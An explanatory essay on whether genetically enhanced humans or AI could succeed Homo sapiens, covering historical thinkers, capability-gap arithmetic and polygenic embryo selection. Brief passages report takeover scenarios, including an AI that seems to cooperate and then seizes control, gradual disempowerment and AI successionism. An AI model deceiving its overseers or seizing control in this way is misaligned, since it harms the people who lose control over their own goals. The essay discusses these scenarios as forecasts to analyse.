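# Human enhancement and artificial intelligence as successors to Homo sapiens: competition or convergence

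## What would it mean for something to succeed Homo sapiens?

A successor to *Homo sapiens*, the only living human species, would take its place either as the main holder of power on Earth or as the heir to its lineage or values. The literature covers two broad possibilities. People may use genetic, medical or electronic means to exceed the normal human range, which ethicists call human enhancement, or artificial intelligence (AI) may take over. Most comparisons are between future machines and people as they are now, and leave out the possibility that people will have changed by the time those machines arrive.

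Whether a given future counts as a succession depends on what "succeed" means. People also use a related term, "human extinction", in different ways. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) writes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take it to mean that our species disappears for good. But many futurists count any successors as part of humanity, even wholly nonbiological ones, though some add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. On that broader definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish quite soon without human extinction. So two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve this species and the other would be glad to see something better replace it.

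### Four senses of succession

In the biological sense, a successor is a new species that descends from the present one. *The Future of Man*, a Scientific American article from about 2009, explains that earlier human species arose when a small group was separated from the rest for many generations, adapted to new conditions and could no longer reproduce successfully with the parent population. By 10,000 years ago people had settled every continent except Antarctica, but they kept just enough contact to remain one species, and modern transport is now mixing them further. The article then imagines parents who give their children an IQ of 150 and a lifespan of 150 years. Such children might grow rich, keep to their own kind and diverge genetically from everyone else. Their wealth is an extra assumption, though. Enhancement could just as well produce a new species of a few thousand people who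 can have children only with one another and who live under the rule of others. The process would also be slow, since ten generations of separation would take more than two centuries.

Power can shift much faster, and without any change in anyone's genes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a comparison of rival forecasts, includes one in which humanity loses control over superintelligent AI and becomes extinct or permanently disempowered. A single system might seize control suddenly after seeming to cooperate, or people might cede control gradually as AI systems replace them in every economic, political and social function. If the gradual version stopped short of extinction, AI systems would run the world while billions of people remained alive and biologically unchanged. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a useful test for such cases: whether humanity still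 sets its own goals. A population that no longer does so has lost power, even if it lives comfortably. The same work notes growing support for AI successionism, the view that AI should inherit the world from humanity, even if humanity ends.

An heir to human values carries on what people care about, whatever its body is made of. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hard case in which no biological humans remain but computer emulations of human minds continue to operate. A biologist would have to call humanity extinct, but someone who cares mainly about memories, friendships and projects might not. Writing in Salon (2023), Torres calls the permanent loss of the species "terminal extinction" and reserves "final extinction" for the case where the species also leaves no successors. In "normative extinction" there are successors, but they lack some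 attribute or capacity that matters. Much of the disagreement about AI heirs is over which attribute or capacity that is.

Outliving humanity is different from ruling in its place or carrying its values forward. If a virus killed everyone tomorrow, some data centres would keep running until the power failed, but they would do neither. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human extinction strictly, as the absence of any living member of *Homo sapiens*. Under this definition, a catastrophe that killed billions or ended civilisation would not count as extinction if anyone survived, even if the survivors were too few to sustain a population.

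These senses are easy to confuse. Torres classes leading transhumanists (advocates of radical enhancement) as "pro-extinctionist", on the ground that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world ruled by its successors. That may be right, but losing power is different from dying out, and the article doesn't argue that the first would lead to the second.

### The candidates, and how they could relate

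Doctors have so far used most biomedical technology to restore abilities such as sight or movement. *Human Enhancement*, a 2016 Pew Research Center overview, describes two possible outcomes if the aim shifts from repair to improvement. One is "humanity plus", people who are much smarter, stronger and healthier but still recognisably human. The other is "post-humanity". A posthuman is a descendant of humans, biological or digital, so changed that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*.

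Genetically enhanced people are the most familiar candidate. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already give parents several embryos, and embryo selection uses genetic tests to choose which to implant. For traits influenced by many genes, the test yields a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Selection is limited to the embryos a couple produces. Heritable genome editing goes further by changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. As Pew Research Center explains, an edit to an embryo of eight or sixteen cells would reach the trillions of cells in the resulting person's body, and that person's descendants too.

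Another candidate is a person with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Pew Research Center describes an early case from the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, where researchers announced in April 2016 that they had implanted a chip in the brain of a quadriplegic man. The chip sent signals to a sleeve around his arm, which let him pick up a glass of water, swipe a credit card and play a video game. This is restoration, because these abilities are within the normal human range. A BCI would be an enhancement if it gave its user abilities that nobody has without one. Merging would go further, joining a human mind and an AI so closely that they act as one system.

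An uploaded mind, or brain emulation, would be a detailed model of a particular brain running on a computer. It would have no biological part, but it would start with that person's memories and character. An AI system with no human part is not built from anyone's brain or genome, although people write and train it and it may learn a great deal from what people have written.

The version of AI that most worries forecasters is superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Reviewing a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch distinguishes three forms it could take: a mind of higher quality, a large team of Einsteins, and a fast mind. The fast mind might arrive at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about spacetime, whereas Einstein needed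 a decade.

Any two of these candidates can compete, converge or coexist. They compete when both need the same position or resources and one gains at the other's expense. They converge when they grow so alike, or join so closely, that asking which of them won no longer makes much sense. Merging is the closest form of convergence, but two lineages could also converge without merging, by copying each other's designs. They coexist when both last and stay distinct. The relation can differ from one sense of succession to another. For example, enhanced people and AI systems might coexist as populations for centuries while competing hard over who makes the decisions.

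### A short history of the idea

For most of Western history, the question could hardly arise. Torres recounts that until the early nineteenth century, scholars accepted the Great Chain of Being, a view of nature in which God's perfection guarantees that no kind of creature ever disappears. Georges Cuvier and others then refuted it. Christian belief also ruled out a world that carried on without people, and it began to weaken among the educated classes soon afterwards.

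Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler asked what would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that it would be the machines people were building. He argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, and that engineers kept adding the self-regulating parts that would one day serve machines as intellect serves people.

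This is succession in power alone, because humans live on under the machines as horses and dogs live under humans. Butler expects humans to be better off for it, since machines need people to feed them, mend them and above all build more of them. But he recognizes that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs, which humans have an interest in bringing about, and that kind treatment would then no longer be guaranteed. The letter ends by urging the destruction of every machine. It also contains a joke about fertile steam engines, so it is hard to say how much of it Butler meant.

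In Butler's letter the machines do nearly all the developing, but the physicist J. D. Bernal gave that role to people in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He considered altering the "germ plasm", the hereditary material, but judged the method slow and bound by the limits of flesh and blood, so he preferred surgery. After a person had spent 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, surgeons would move the brain into a rigid cylinder. An artificial heart and lungs would supply the brain with blood, and its nerves would connect to instruments and mechanical limbs.

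Bernal reasoned that once surgeons could wire a nerve to a machine, they could wire it to another brain. He expected compound minds that would outlive their members, and eventually synthetic parts in place of brain cells. He was describing brain interfaces, merged minds and something close to uploading before the electronic computer existed. In a later chapter, he describes the result as virtually a new species, or several, gives the scheme about an even chance, and suggests that the changed part of mankind might leave the Earth to the rest. His scheme includes no machines that rival humanity. People create artificial life, but they keep it as a tool and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

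The British mathematician I. J. Good revived the idea of machines as rivals. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added, in the passage that Koch reprints, that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to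 tell them how to keep it under control.

Good nevertheless held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. This argument relies heavily on the definition. If a machine beats everyone at everything, including machine design, the first round of improvement follows almost immediately, but the definition does not establish how far or how fast later rounds would go. It is also unclear whether Good meant "any man however clever" to include an enhanced one.

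In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the machine and human strands together. He foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial descendants have taken its place. In his account, the takeover is complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, which is also when Butler's guarantee lapses.

People might also move their minds into machines. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a *New Yorker* review of Moravec's book, quotes a procedure he imagined for doing this. A robot surgeon works on a conscious patient, models one thin layer of brain tissue in software, and lets the patient switch between tissue and model with a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a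 machine. Leithauser wondered whether a deathless human being would still be human.

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec conceded that robots could soon "displace us from existence", but he was not much alarmed because he regarded them as humanity's children. To count them as heirs, however, someone still has to show that they would carry forward something people value.

Moravec's talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), given between the two books, contains all three relations. Unmodified humans stay on Earth and live off taxes on robot industries. People who have turned themselves into machines must leave for space, where they trade designs with runaway robot companies until their different origins hardly show. Those who fail to keep up with their neighbours are likely to be eaten. Moravec said that whether this amounts to a worthy successor or to humanity transforming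 itself depends on one's point of view.

### AI in December 2026

Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and no public AI model meets his definition today. But AI systems now do part of the work his argument depended on. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. In 2015, the advances Koch highlighted in Scientific American were programs that matched faces to passports at border crossings and others that taught themselves to play Atari games. People still build the chips and keep the power stations running, so machines still depend on people in the way that reassured Butler.

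## Does "humans versus machines" wrongly assume that humans stay the same?

The moving-baseline argument holds that it is a mistake to compare future machines with present-day people, because humans will change as well. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasts that AI will overtake humanity compare AI at some future date with people as they are today.
2. By that date, genetic engineering, brain interfaces or other kinds of enhancement may have made people more capable.
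3. A fair comparison sets AI at a given date against people at the same date.
4. So if people do improve, a comparison with present-day people makes AI look stronger, relative to humanity, than it will be.

This is a good argument for a modest conclusion, but it doesn't show that enhanced people will stay ahead of machines, or even level with them.

### What a moving baseline changes

If A(t) is the ability of AI at time t and H(t) is the ability of humans, the gap between them is A(t) − H(t). A forecaster who assumes that humans stay at today's level calculates A(t) − H(0) instead. That overstates the gap by H(t) − H(0), the amount humans have improved by time t. Even if humans improve, AI may still be ahead and the gap may still be growing.

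Whether people or AI lead depends on where each starts and how fast each improves. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of ability, AI scores 40, and AI gains 6 points a year. If people don't improve, AI catches up in 10 years. If people gain 1 point a year, it takes 12 years, and if they gain 3, it takes 20. If they gain 6 or more, AI never catches up. In general, if people start at H(0) and gain *h* points a year, while AI starts lower at A(0) and gains *a* points a year, with *a* larger than *h*, AI catches up after (H(0) − A(0)) / (*a* − *h*) years. Human improvement therefore delays AI very little when *h* is small compared with *a*. If AI is already ahead when enhancement begins, people have to gain more points a year than AI to narrow the gap. Equal percentage growth would widen it. For example, if AI is at 200 and people are at 100, the gap doubles when both scores double.

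All this treats ability as a single number. In *Smarter machines are going to need wiser humans*, the futurist Jamie Metzl objects to the idea of intelligence as a single ladder on which machines climb past people. The history of computing gives his objection some support. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. But the formula still works if we apply it to each ability separately. The relevant abilities for succession in power are those needed to run companies, do research, win wars and persuade others, and a lead in those would matter even if people stayed ahead in something else.

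*Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that genetic changes take about 18 years to show their effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computer speed and memory would double twelve times, or increase roughly 4,000-fold, before the first engineered children came of age. Faster hardware does not necessarily bring an equal gain in ability, so Hawking's figures do not show that machines would become 4,000 times more capable. But genetic enhancement would still take about 18 years to show its effect, however quickly machines improved.

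Hawking called most urgently for direct connections between computers and the brain, so that machines would add to human intelligence, but newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to keep ahead of computers. *Response to Stephen Hawking*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), answered the newspaper version before the correction came out. Kurzweil thought that machines beyond the human level would arrive by the time the first genetically engineered generation grew up, and he agreed with Hawking about brain connections.

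### Amplifying people

Machines can also raise H without changing anyone's genes. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) called this intelligence amplification and presented it as an alternative route to superhuman minds. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is best known for predicting that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. In the paper, this intelligence might be a standalone machine, a computer network together with its users, a person with a very intimate computer interface, or a biologically improved human.

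Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so engineers could build on what exists, whereas AI researchers would first have to work out what people are and then build machines that are all of that. Amplification was also already under way, mostly unrecognised by the people developing it. Vinge counted any improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on as a gain over natural intelligence. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

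The projects Vinge recommended sound fairly tame now. They included network access for people away from their desks, chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He also suggested that local networks might make a group of people work as a "combination organism". He expected the internet to advance fastest and thought it might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else did. His more radical proposals involved direct links to the brain, including experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop with an electronic grid already in place.

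It is unclear how amplification affects the gap, because H could measure the ability of a person with all available tools or of a person working alone. If tools count, every advance in A also raises H, since someone who can ask an AI system a question and repeat the answer will rarely do much worse than the system. H could then hardly fall behind, but only because the machine's ability counts as the person's. If H is the ability of a person working alone, most of Vinge's projects barely raise it. Amplification keeps people in contention only if they continue to add something that the machine would lack without them.

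It is also unclear which people H describes. If H rises because a few thousand people have become far more capable, everyone else faces a gap with them as well as with the machines. Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying humans was safer than building AI, but he couldn't conclude that it was. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one. In the best outcome he could describe, humans become their own successors and treat those who stay unaltered kindly.

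In *As Our AI Systems Get Better, So Must We*, Metzl recommends a milder form of amplification. Metzl argues that if people stay as they are while AI keeps improving, AI will exceed them in more and more domains. Metzl doesn't believe that slowing AI down would work, because the world is so competitive and its shared institutions are so weak, and concludes that people must improve too. They would do this mostly by learning which parts of each task humans do best, which parts AI does best, and which the two do best together. Metzl expects people to become "different humans" as they co-evolve with AI, rather than be replaced by it.

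Finding a better division of labour is sensible advice, but it doesn't raise H by much. It finds better uses for abilities that people already have, and those uses may become fewer as A rises. Metzl's answer is that human intelligence comes from billions of years of evolution in living bodies, and that AI can imitate it but by definition never fully replicate it. He may be right, but an AI system would not need to replicate human intelligence to do better than people at the things that give them power.

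### BioFuture vs. MachineFuture

In 2002 Gregory Stock and Ray Kurzweil, who both expected humans to change radically, disagreed in public about what would follow. Stock directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA and had just written *Redesigning Humans*, a book about genetic enhancement. In *The Last Human* (2002), he wrote that the ultimate question of the era was whether the cutting edge of life would shift from flesh to silicon. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, arranged the debate in Palo Alto on 27 April. According to the organiser's summary in KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil to debate Stock on ‘BioFuture vs. MachineFuture’* (2002), Stock expected a widespread reworking of human biology, and computers that grew more intelligent but stayed largely outside the body. Kurzweil accepted the biological changes but also expected routine links between brains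 and computers by 2030. He expected the nonbiological part of a person to be far more powerful than the biological part by 2040.

Two people who attended the debate wrote rather different accounts of it. Reason's *What's the purpose of life?* presents Stock mainly as a sceptic about cyborgs. In this account, he argued that melding biology and machinery is so complex that most life extension and physical enhancement over the next few decades will come from biotechnology. He refused to have brain surgery for the equivalent of "an electronic toaster". He also predicted drugs without side effects that would let people feel happy and fulfilled all the time. Kurzweil replied that creating knowledge was a better purpose for a life than feeling good, and that biology has profound limits which nanotechnology lacks. He predicted that the nonbiological part of a person would become a million trillion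 times more powerful than the rest, and that biology would become trivial.

The other witness, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted an account to a mailing list two days later. In this version, Stock argued that pure AI would have a tremendous advantage over biology and would pull ahead so fast that it would leave people to their own resources. Stock thought people would remain biological because uploading and brain interfaces would be infeasibly hard, especially compared with building machine intelligence. Kurzweil held that AI would never pull ahead, because humans and machines would be integrated throughout. Yudkowsky found Stock much more sensible and thought Kurzweil had lost.

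Yudkowsky had a stake in pure AI, so the verdict is not neutral. But the organiser's summary fits this account of Stock's view well, and nothing in *Reason* contradicts it. There, too, Stock asked Kurzweil what the purpose of life would be once nonbiological intelligences were more creative than people.

Kurzweil claims that the gap between AI and humans, A(t) − H(t), stays close to zero because H comes to contain A. Seven months earlier he was more cautious, writing that even direct brain links would let humans keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until about the middle of the century. Eventually, he wrote, a hybrid brain would be at least 99.999 per cent nonbiological. If integration means becoming almost entirely nonbiological, the claim that AI never pulls ahead may mean little more than that people will regard the AI that does so as part of themselves.

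Stock claims that the gap will become enormous and that people can live with it, which makes the contest irrelevant. A contest needs two sides that want the same thing and a result that depends on how well each of them does. If AI gets far enough ahead, no enhancement that people could manage would change who leads, and if AI also leaves people alone, their future doesn't depend on who leads. Longer lives and better bodies would then be worth having for their own sake, and a vastly more intelligent machine would matter about as much to people as human science matters to whales. Stock accepts that humans will change but doesn't use this to argue that they will keep up.

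The position also assumes that merging will stay infeasible and that AI will leave people enough to live on. Yudkowsky and several others disputed the first assumption in the question session. They said that even if uploading is too hard for humans, it may not be too hard for machine intelligences, which Stock conceded would exist and would even want to help. This is a strong reply, because if A gets high enough, it can raise H too, and people would have a choice about whether to stay biological.

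Stock seems to have moved toward a similar view. His book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, dated 2026, returns to the same questions. According to Mindplex's review, *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), Stock now believes that people will be able to upload themselves within the next 200 years, and that those who insist on staying biological could eventually disappear. Even in the scenario where people stay essentially biological, they gradually adopt AI implants. So he and Kurzweil now disagree only about timing, though the difference between decades and two centuries is still large.

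The new book has more to offer than the debate did on whether AI would leave people enough. In an extract, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock argues that AI has no reason to fight people over the planet because the two live in different realms. On this account, humans thrive in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface, whereas AI does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space. Moravec had imagined much the same division in 1991. The division doesn't describe the present, however, because Stock also describes people toiling to build server farms, power plants and chip factories for AI and to mine its rare earths, all on Earth.

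The larger change since 2002 is that Stock no longer expects people and AI to go their separate ways. Mindplex reports that the book treats them as parts of one "superorganism", in which people build and maintain the infrastructure that AI needs. AI's dependence on people is Stock's main reason for thinking extinction unlikely, as it was Butler's reason in 1863 for expecting machines to treat people kindly. But people may also come to depend on AI. The extract describes how a superintelligence that had grown tired of humanity might get rid of it by waiting a hundred years while people handed over their vehicles, factories, commerce and power grids, and then switching itself off. Stock doesn't think this likely, but the AI in this story does what he expected AI to do in 2002, which is to leave people to their own resources. People who had forgotten how to run their own affairs might not survive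 that, so the contest between humans and machines is beside the point only as long as people could manage without AI.

### The limits of protein

The strongest objection to relying on biology to keep up with machines comes from Moravec's *After Life* (1989). Moravec grants that genetic engineering may seem an easy solution. Designers could improve each generation with mathematics, simulation and experiment, as they improve aircraft, and give people better brains and bodies fit for space. But he concludes that an engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because it would still be made of protein and its brain would still be made of neurons. Protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and radiation damages it easily. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components in 1989 already switched billions of times.

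Moravec's reasoning is more careful than that phrase suggests. He expected biotechnology and conventional engineering to merge into a single set of techniques for all materials. A robot's designers could then use anything, including living tissue, while the designers of an engineered human would have to make everything by protein synthesis guided by DNA. The best design from a restricted set can't be better than the best design from the full set. It could be equally good, though, so Moravec's argument also depends on the restriction ruling out the best designs.

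Sensitivity to heat and radiation matters a great deal in space and much less in an office. Slow neurons look like a more general handicap, but Moravec's own figures weaken that argument. He estimates in the same essay that the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions per second, about as much as the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time, and that the whole brain does ten thousand times more. A very large number of slow parts can evidently do a lot. The brain's parts can't run at electronic speed, however, and nothing obvious prevents a machine from having as many parts that do.

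If Moravec is right, H has a ceiling and A has a higher one, so A eventually leads. His argument doesn't establish when, and the human ceiling could be very high. The physicist Stephen Hsu estimates that it is about 100 standard deviations above the present average. Moravec's objection also concerns only ability. He remarks that only "human chauvinists" would see an advantage in a being that keeps more of the original human limitations, but someone who wants an heir to the human lineage might reasonably see one.

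Hsu's 2015 Nautilus essay, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, contains what is in effect a reply to Moravec, although it doesn't mention him. Hsu was an adviser to the Chinese genomics company BGI and had founded its Cognitive Genomics Lab, so he was arguing for the importance of his own field. He grants that tinkering with a machine looks easier than modifying a species one generation at a time. But he expects genomics to speed up human modification, and he thinks ethics will slow work on machines once they reach human level, since rebooting a sentient being is a more serious matter than rebooting an operating system.

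Hsu's main reply was that people have to design the machines. He described AI research as a search through an effectively infinite space of possible programs, very few of which would be intelligent. He noted that a handful of exceptional people, such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann, had led the computer revolution, and said the field was now pushing even very bright researchers to their limits. He quoted Noam Chomsky's 1983 suggestion that physics and mathematics may already have run into the genetic limits of human intelligence. Hsu thought neural networks might be going the same way, because they worked but nobody really understood why. A researcher might get lucky and find a design beyond their understanding, but Hsu found it "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension".

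On this view, people and machines improve each other in a feedback loop. Smarter people invent better machine-learning methods, and those methods make it easier to find genetic variants that affect intelligence, which leads to smarter people. Hsu was already using machine learning on genomic data for this purpose. He expected enhanced humans to drive change for the next hundred years, among vast machine intellects and hybrids of the two, while ordinary humans could no longer follow what was happening.

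In a loop like this, the growth of machine intelligence depends on human intelligence, and the reverse. This is better than treating the two as separate curves, but it doesn't show that people keep up, because anything that makes people smarter also makes them better at building AI. If enhanced people were better at improving machines than at improving their own children, the loop would widen the gap. Hsu seems to have seen this, since he allows that machines may eventually surpass enhanced humans too. As a reply to Moravec, the argument is therefore about timing, since it implies that machines can't get far ahead until people have become smarter.

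Developments since 2015 have gone against it. The AI systems that impressed Hsu then could beat people at recognising images and handwritten characters. Ten years later he published a peer-reviewed physics paper in *Physics Letters B* whose central idea came from an AI model. Hsu's *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested a new way to test whether certain changes to quantum mechanics would conflict with relativity, and produced the equations at the core of the physics paper. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics*, published in February 2026, reports that one model proposed a formula for how gluons (the particles that carry the strong nuclear force) interact, and that another model proved it. Physics is one of the two fields Chomsky had given as examples of people reaching their genetic limits.

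Researchers without genetic enhancement built these models, and they did it without first reaching the deeper comprehension that Hsu thought they would need. A child born from an embryo edited when Hsu's essay appeared would be about ten today. The builders trained larger networks on more data with more computing power and kept what worked, and the inner workings of the resulting systems remain poorly understood. Vinge had made a similar mistake in assuming that AI researchers would have to find out what people really are before they could match them. Hsu's own essay contains a counterexample. It says that evolution found human intelligence by brute force, and evolution involves no understanding. The engineers' search was far better directed, but they too could make steady progress without fully understanding why their products worked.

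Human expertise remained a bottleneck in another way, because somebody had to check the results. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* quotes Hsu's comparison of AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius", whose mistakes even experts can miss. A physicist writing for Anthropic guided one of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, through a calculation that took two weeks instead of the usual year. The model went through more than 110 drafts and was sloppy enough that the physicist considered expert knowledge essential. The physicist also wrote that AI was not yet doing science from end to end, but that the project would not have been possible three months earlier. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5. A shortage of people who can check results holds machines back much less than a shortage of people who can come up with ideas.

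Smarter people might still have built better machines sooner. The other half of Hsu's loop, in which machines help to improve people, is as plausible as before, since better AI could speed up genetics as it has sped up physics. But Hsu expected enhanced people to come first and make advanced AI possible. If they come at all, they will now grow up in a world where AI already does research, and they will need to improve faster than AI does to catch up.

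## How far and how fast could genetics raise human intelligence?

Parents who use IVF can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. On present evidence, implanting the top embryo out of ten would raise a child's IQ by between 3 and 7 points on average. Much larger gains would require either many rounds of selection in a laboratory or hundreds of accurate edits to a single embryo, and nobody can do either yet.

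Most genetic testing of embryos aims to prevent disease rather than raise intelligence. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, a painful blood disorder caused by a specific mutation in a single gene. Parents who learn whether an embryo will have the disease have most of the information they wanted. No single gene determines intelligence, so a test for it has to rely on a polygenic score.

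### How a polygenic score works

To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people. At each of many places where people's DNA commonly differs, they count how many copies of one version a person carries (none, one or two) and estimate how much test results rise or fall with each copy. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so researchers remove some of them or adjust the estimates to avoid counting the same effect twice. To calculate a person's score, they multiply the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and add up the products.

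The researchers then test the score on people who weren't in the original data. They usually measure its accuracy by R², the share of the variance in a trait that the score predicts. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) made an intelligence score from about 130,000 variants, using data on 234,569 people. Its R² was only 0.043 in a separate group of young Greek men, which means that everything else, genetic or not, accounted for about 96 per cent of the variance. Their score for height did far better, with an R² of about 0.25.

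To rank embryos, a clinic takes a few cells from each one and reads the DNA, and a company calculates the scores. The average gain in IQ from implanting the top embryo instead of a random one is roughly

i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average of 100. R² is divided by two because only about half of the genetic variance in a population occurs among the children of one couple. The rest is between families, so a couple choosing among their own embryos can't use it. The term i(n) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *n* random draws tends to be. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so with an R² of 0.10 the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

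### Why parents would get less

A genetic score that predicts 10 per cent of the variance in a population usually predicts less between siblings. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. A variant that is common in well-off families can therefore look like a variant for intelligence. Siblings mostly share those circumstances, so comparing them removes the false signal. If the variance predicted falls from 10 to 5 per cent between siblings, the gain from selecting among ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 3.7.

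Not every embryo leads to a birth. Karavani and colleagues note that about 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, and the one with the best score may fail to implant. If parents have ten embryos, each with an even chance of becoming a child, and try them in order from the highest score until one does, the expected gain falls again, from 3.7 points to about 2.7.

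Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos because they could not wait for real ones to grow up. They randomly paired the Greek participants' genomes to make 500 imaginary couples, gave each couple ten simulated embryos by mixing the parents' DNA as in natural reproduction, and scored them. The top-scoring embryo had a predicted advantage of about 3 IQ points over the average, or 2.5 with five embryos to choose from. For individual couples, the advantage ranged from about 1 to 7 points.

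They also tested the height score on 28 real families with up to 20 adult children each, as if the siblings had been embryos in the same dish. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average. The height score was several times more accurate than the one for intelligence. They calculated that even if an intelligence score reached an R² of 0.30, a child selected from ten embryos would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

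### The 14-point claim

Seven years later, the companies advertise much larger gains. In September 2026, the founder of Nucleus Genomics announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", writing, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected difference between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Hardly anyone would deliberately choose the lowest, so a more useful comparison is with an average embryo, for which the company's white paper puts the gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

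Those figures agree with the formula if R² is 0.19, which is what Nucleus reports for siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, so only the 0.19 is open to dispute. Nucleus tested its score against a short set of verbal and numerical questions, then adjusted the result upwards because a short test measures ability with a lot of random error. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since genes affect a child's ability and not her luck on the day of the test, but it exaggerates the score's advantage over older ones.

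The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues for a lower ceiling. It relies on a large study of siblings, which estimated that a polygenic score could capture at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, however much data went into building it. That limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 IQ points, less than the typical 8-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart.

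Nucleus's R² of 0.19 could be compatible with the sibling study's theoretical maximum of 14 per cent if the two figures measure different things. If random error made up 40 per cent of the variance in the study's tests, for example, a ceiling of 14 per cent on the tests would be a ceiling of about 23 per cent on the underlying ability, which is above Nucleus's figure. That figure applies to people of European ancestry, however, and scores are generally less accurate in other populations. Outsiders have limited means of checking such numbers because, as Live Science points out, companies face few requirements to reveal which studies their products rely on.

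Nucleus also says that its score captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If that is right and holds between siblings, a perfect score made from common variants would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 7 points to only about 9. Rare variants could add more, but researchers need much larger samples to find them.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog had recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. Both could be right about the numbers, since selecting by score can raise the average by several points and still miss the best embryo most of the time, as the height score did in the 28 families. But parents who read "smartest embryo" in an advertisement will probably not take it to mean an average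 gain.

### Thresholds and exceptional people

Embryo selection looks much more effective against disease, partly because of how people count cases. In a simulated example in *Science fictions*, choosing among ten embryos lowers expected body mass index (BMI) by about one point. If doctors define severe obesity as a BMI above 40, the same choice cuts the number of cases by nearly 45 per cent, since many people just above the line end up just below it. But someone whose BMI falls from 41 to 40 is hardly any healthier. Cancer is different because a person either has a malignant tumour or doesn't, so a small reduction in genetic risk can be worth having.

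Even for disease, the practical benefit is uncertain. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found that a couple's embryos usually differed only modestly, and advised against using the scores on their own in everyday care.

The same way of counting can make a small gain in intelligence sound large. Live Science quotes Hsu, who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a test that makes a child three times more likely to get into MIT. Among children with an average IQ of 100, about 1 in 740 would score above 145. If selection raised the average by 5 points, about 1 in 260 would, nearly three times as many. This is the best argument that small gains matter, given how much a few exceptional people contributed to early computing. But this kind of selection produces more people like today's most able,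 without producing anyone far beyond them.

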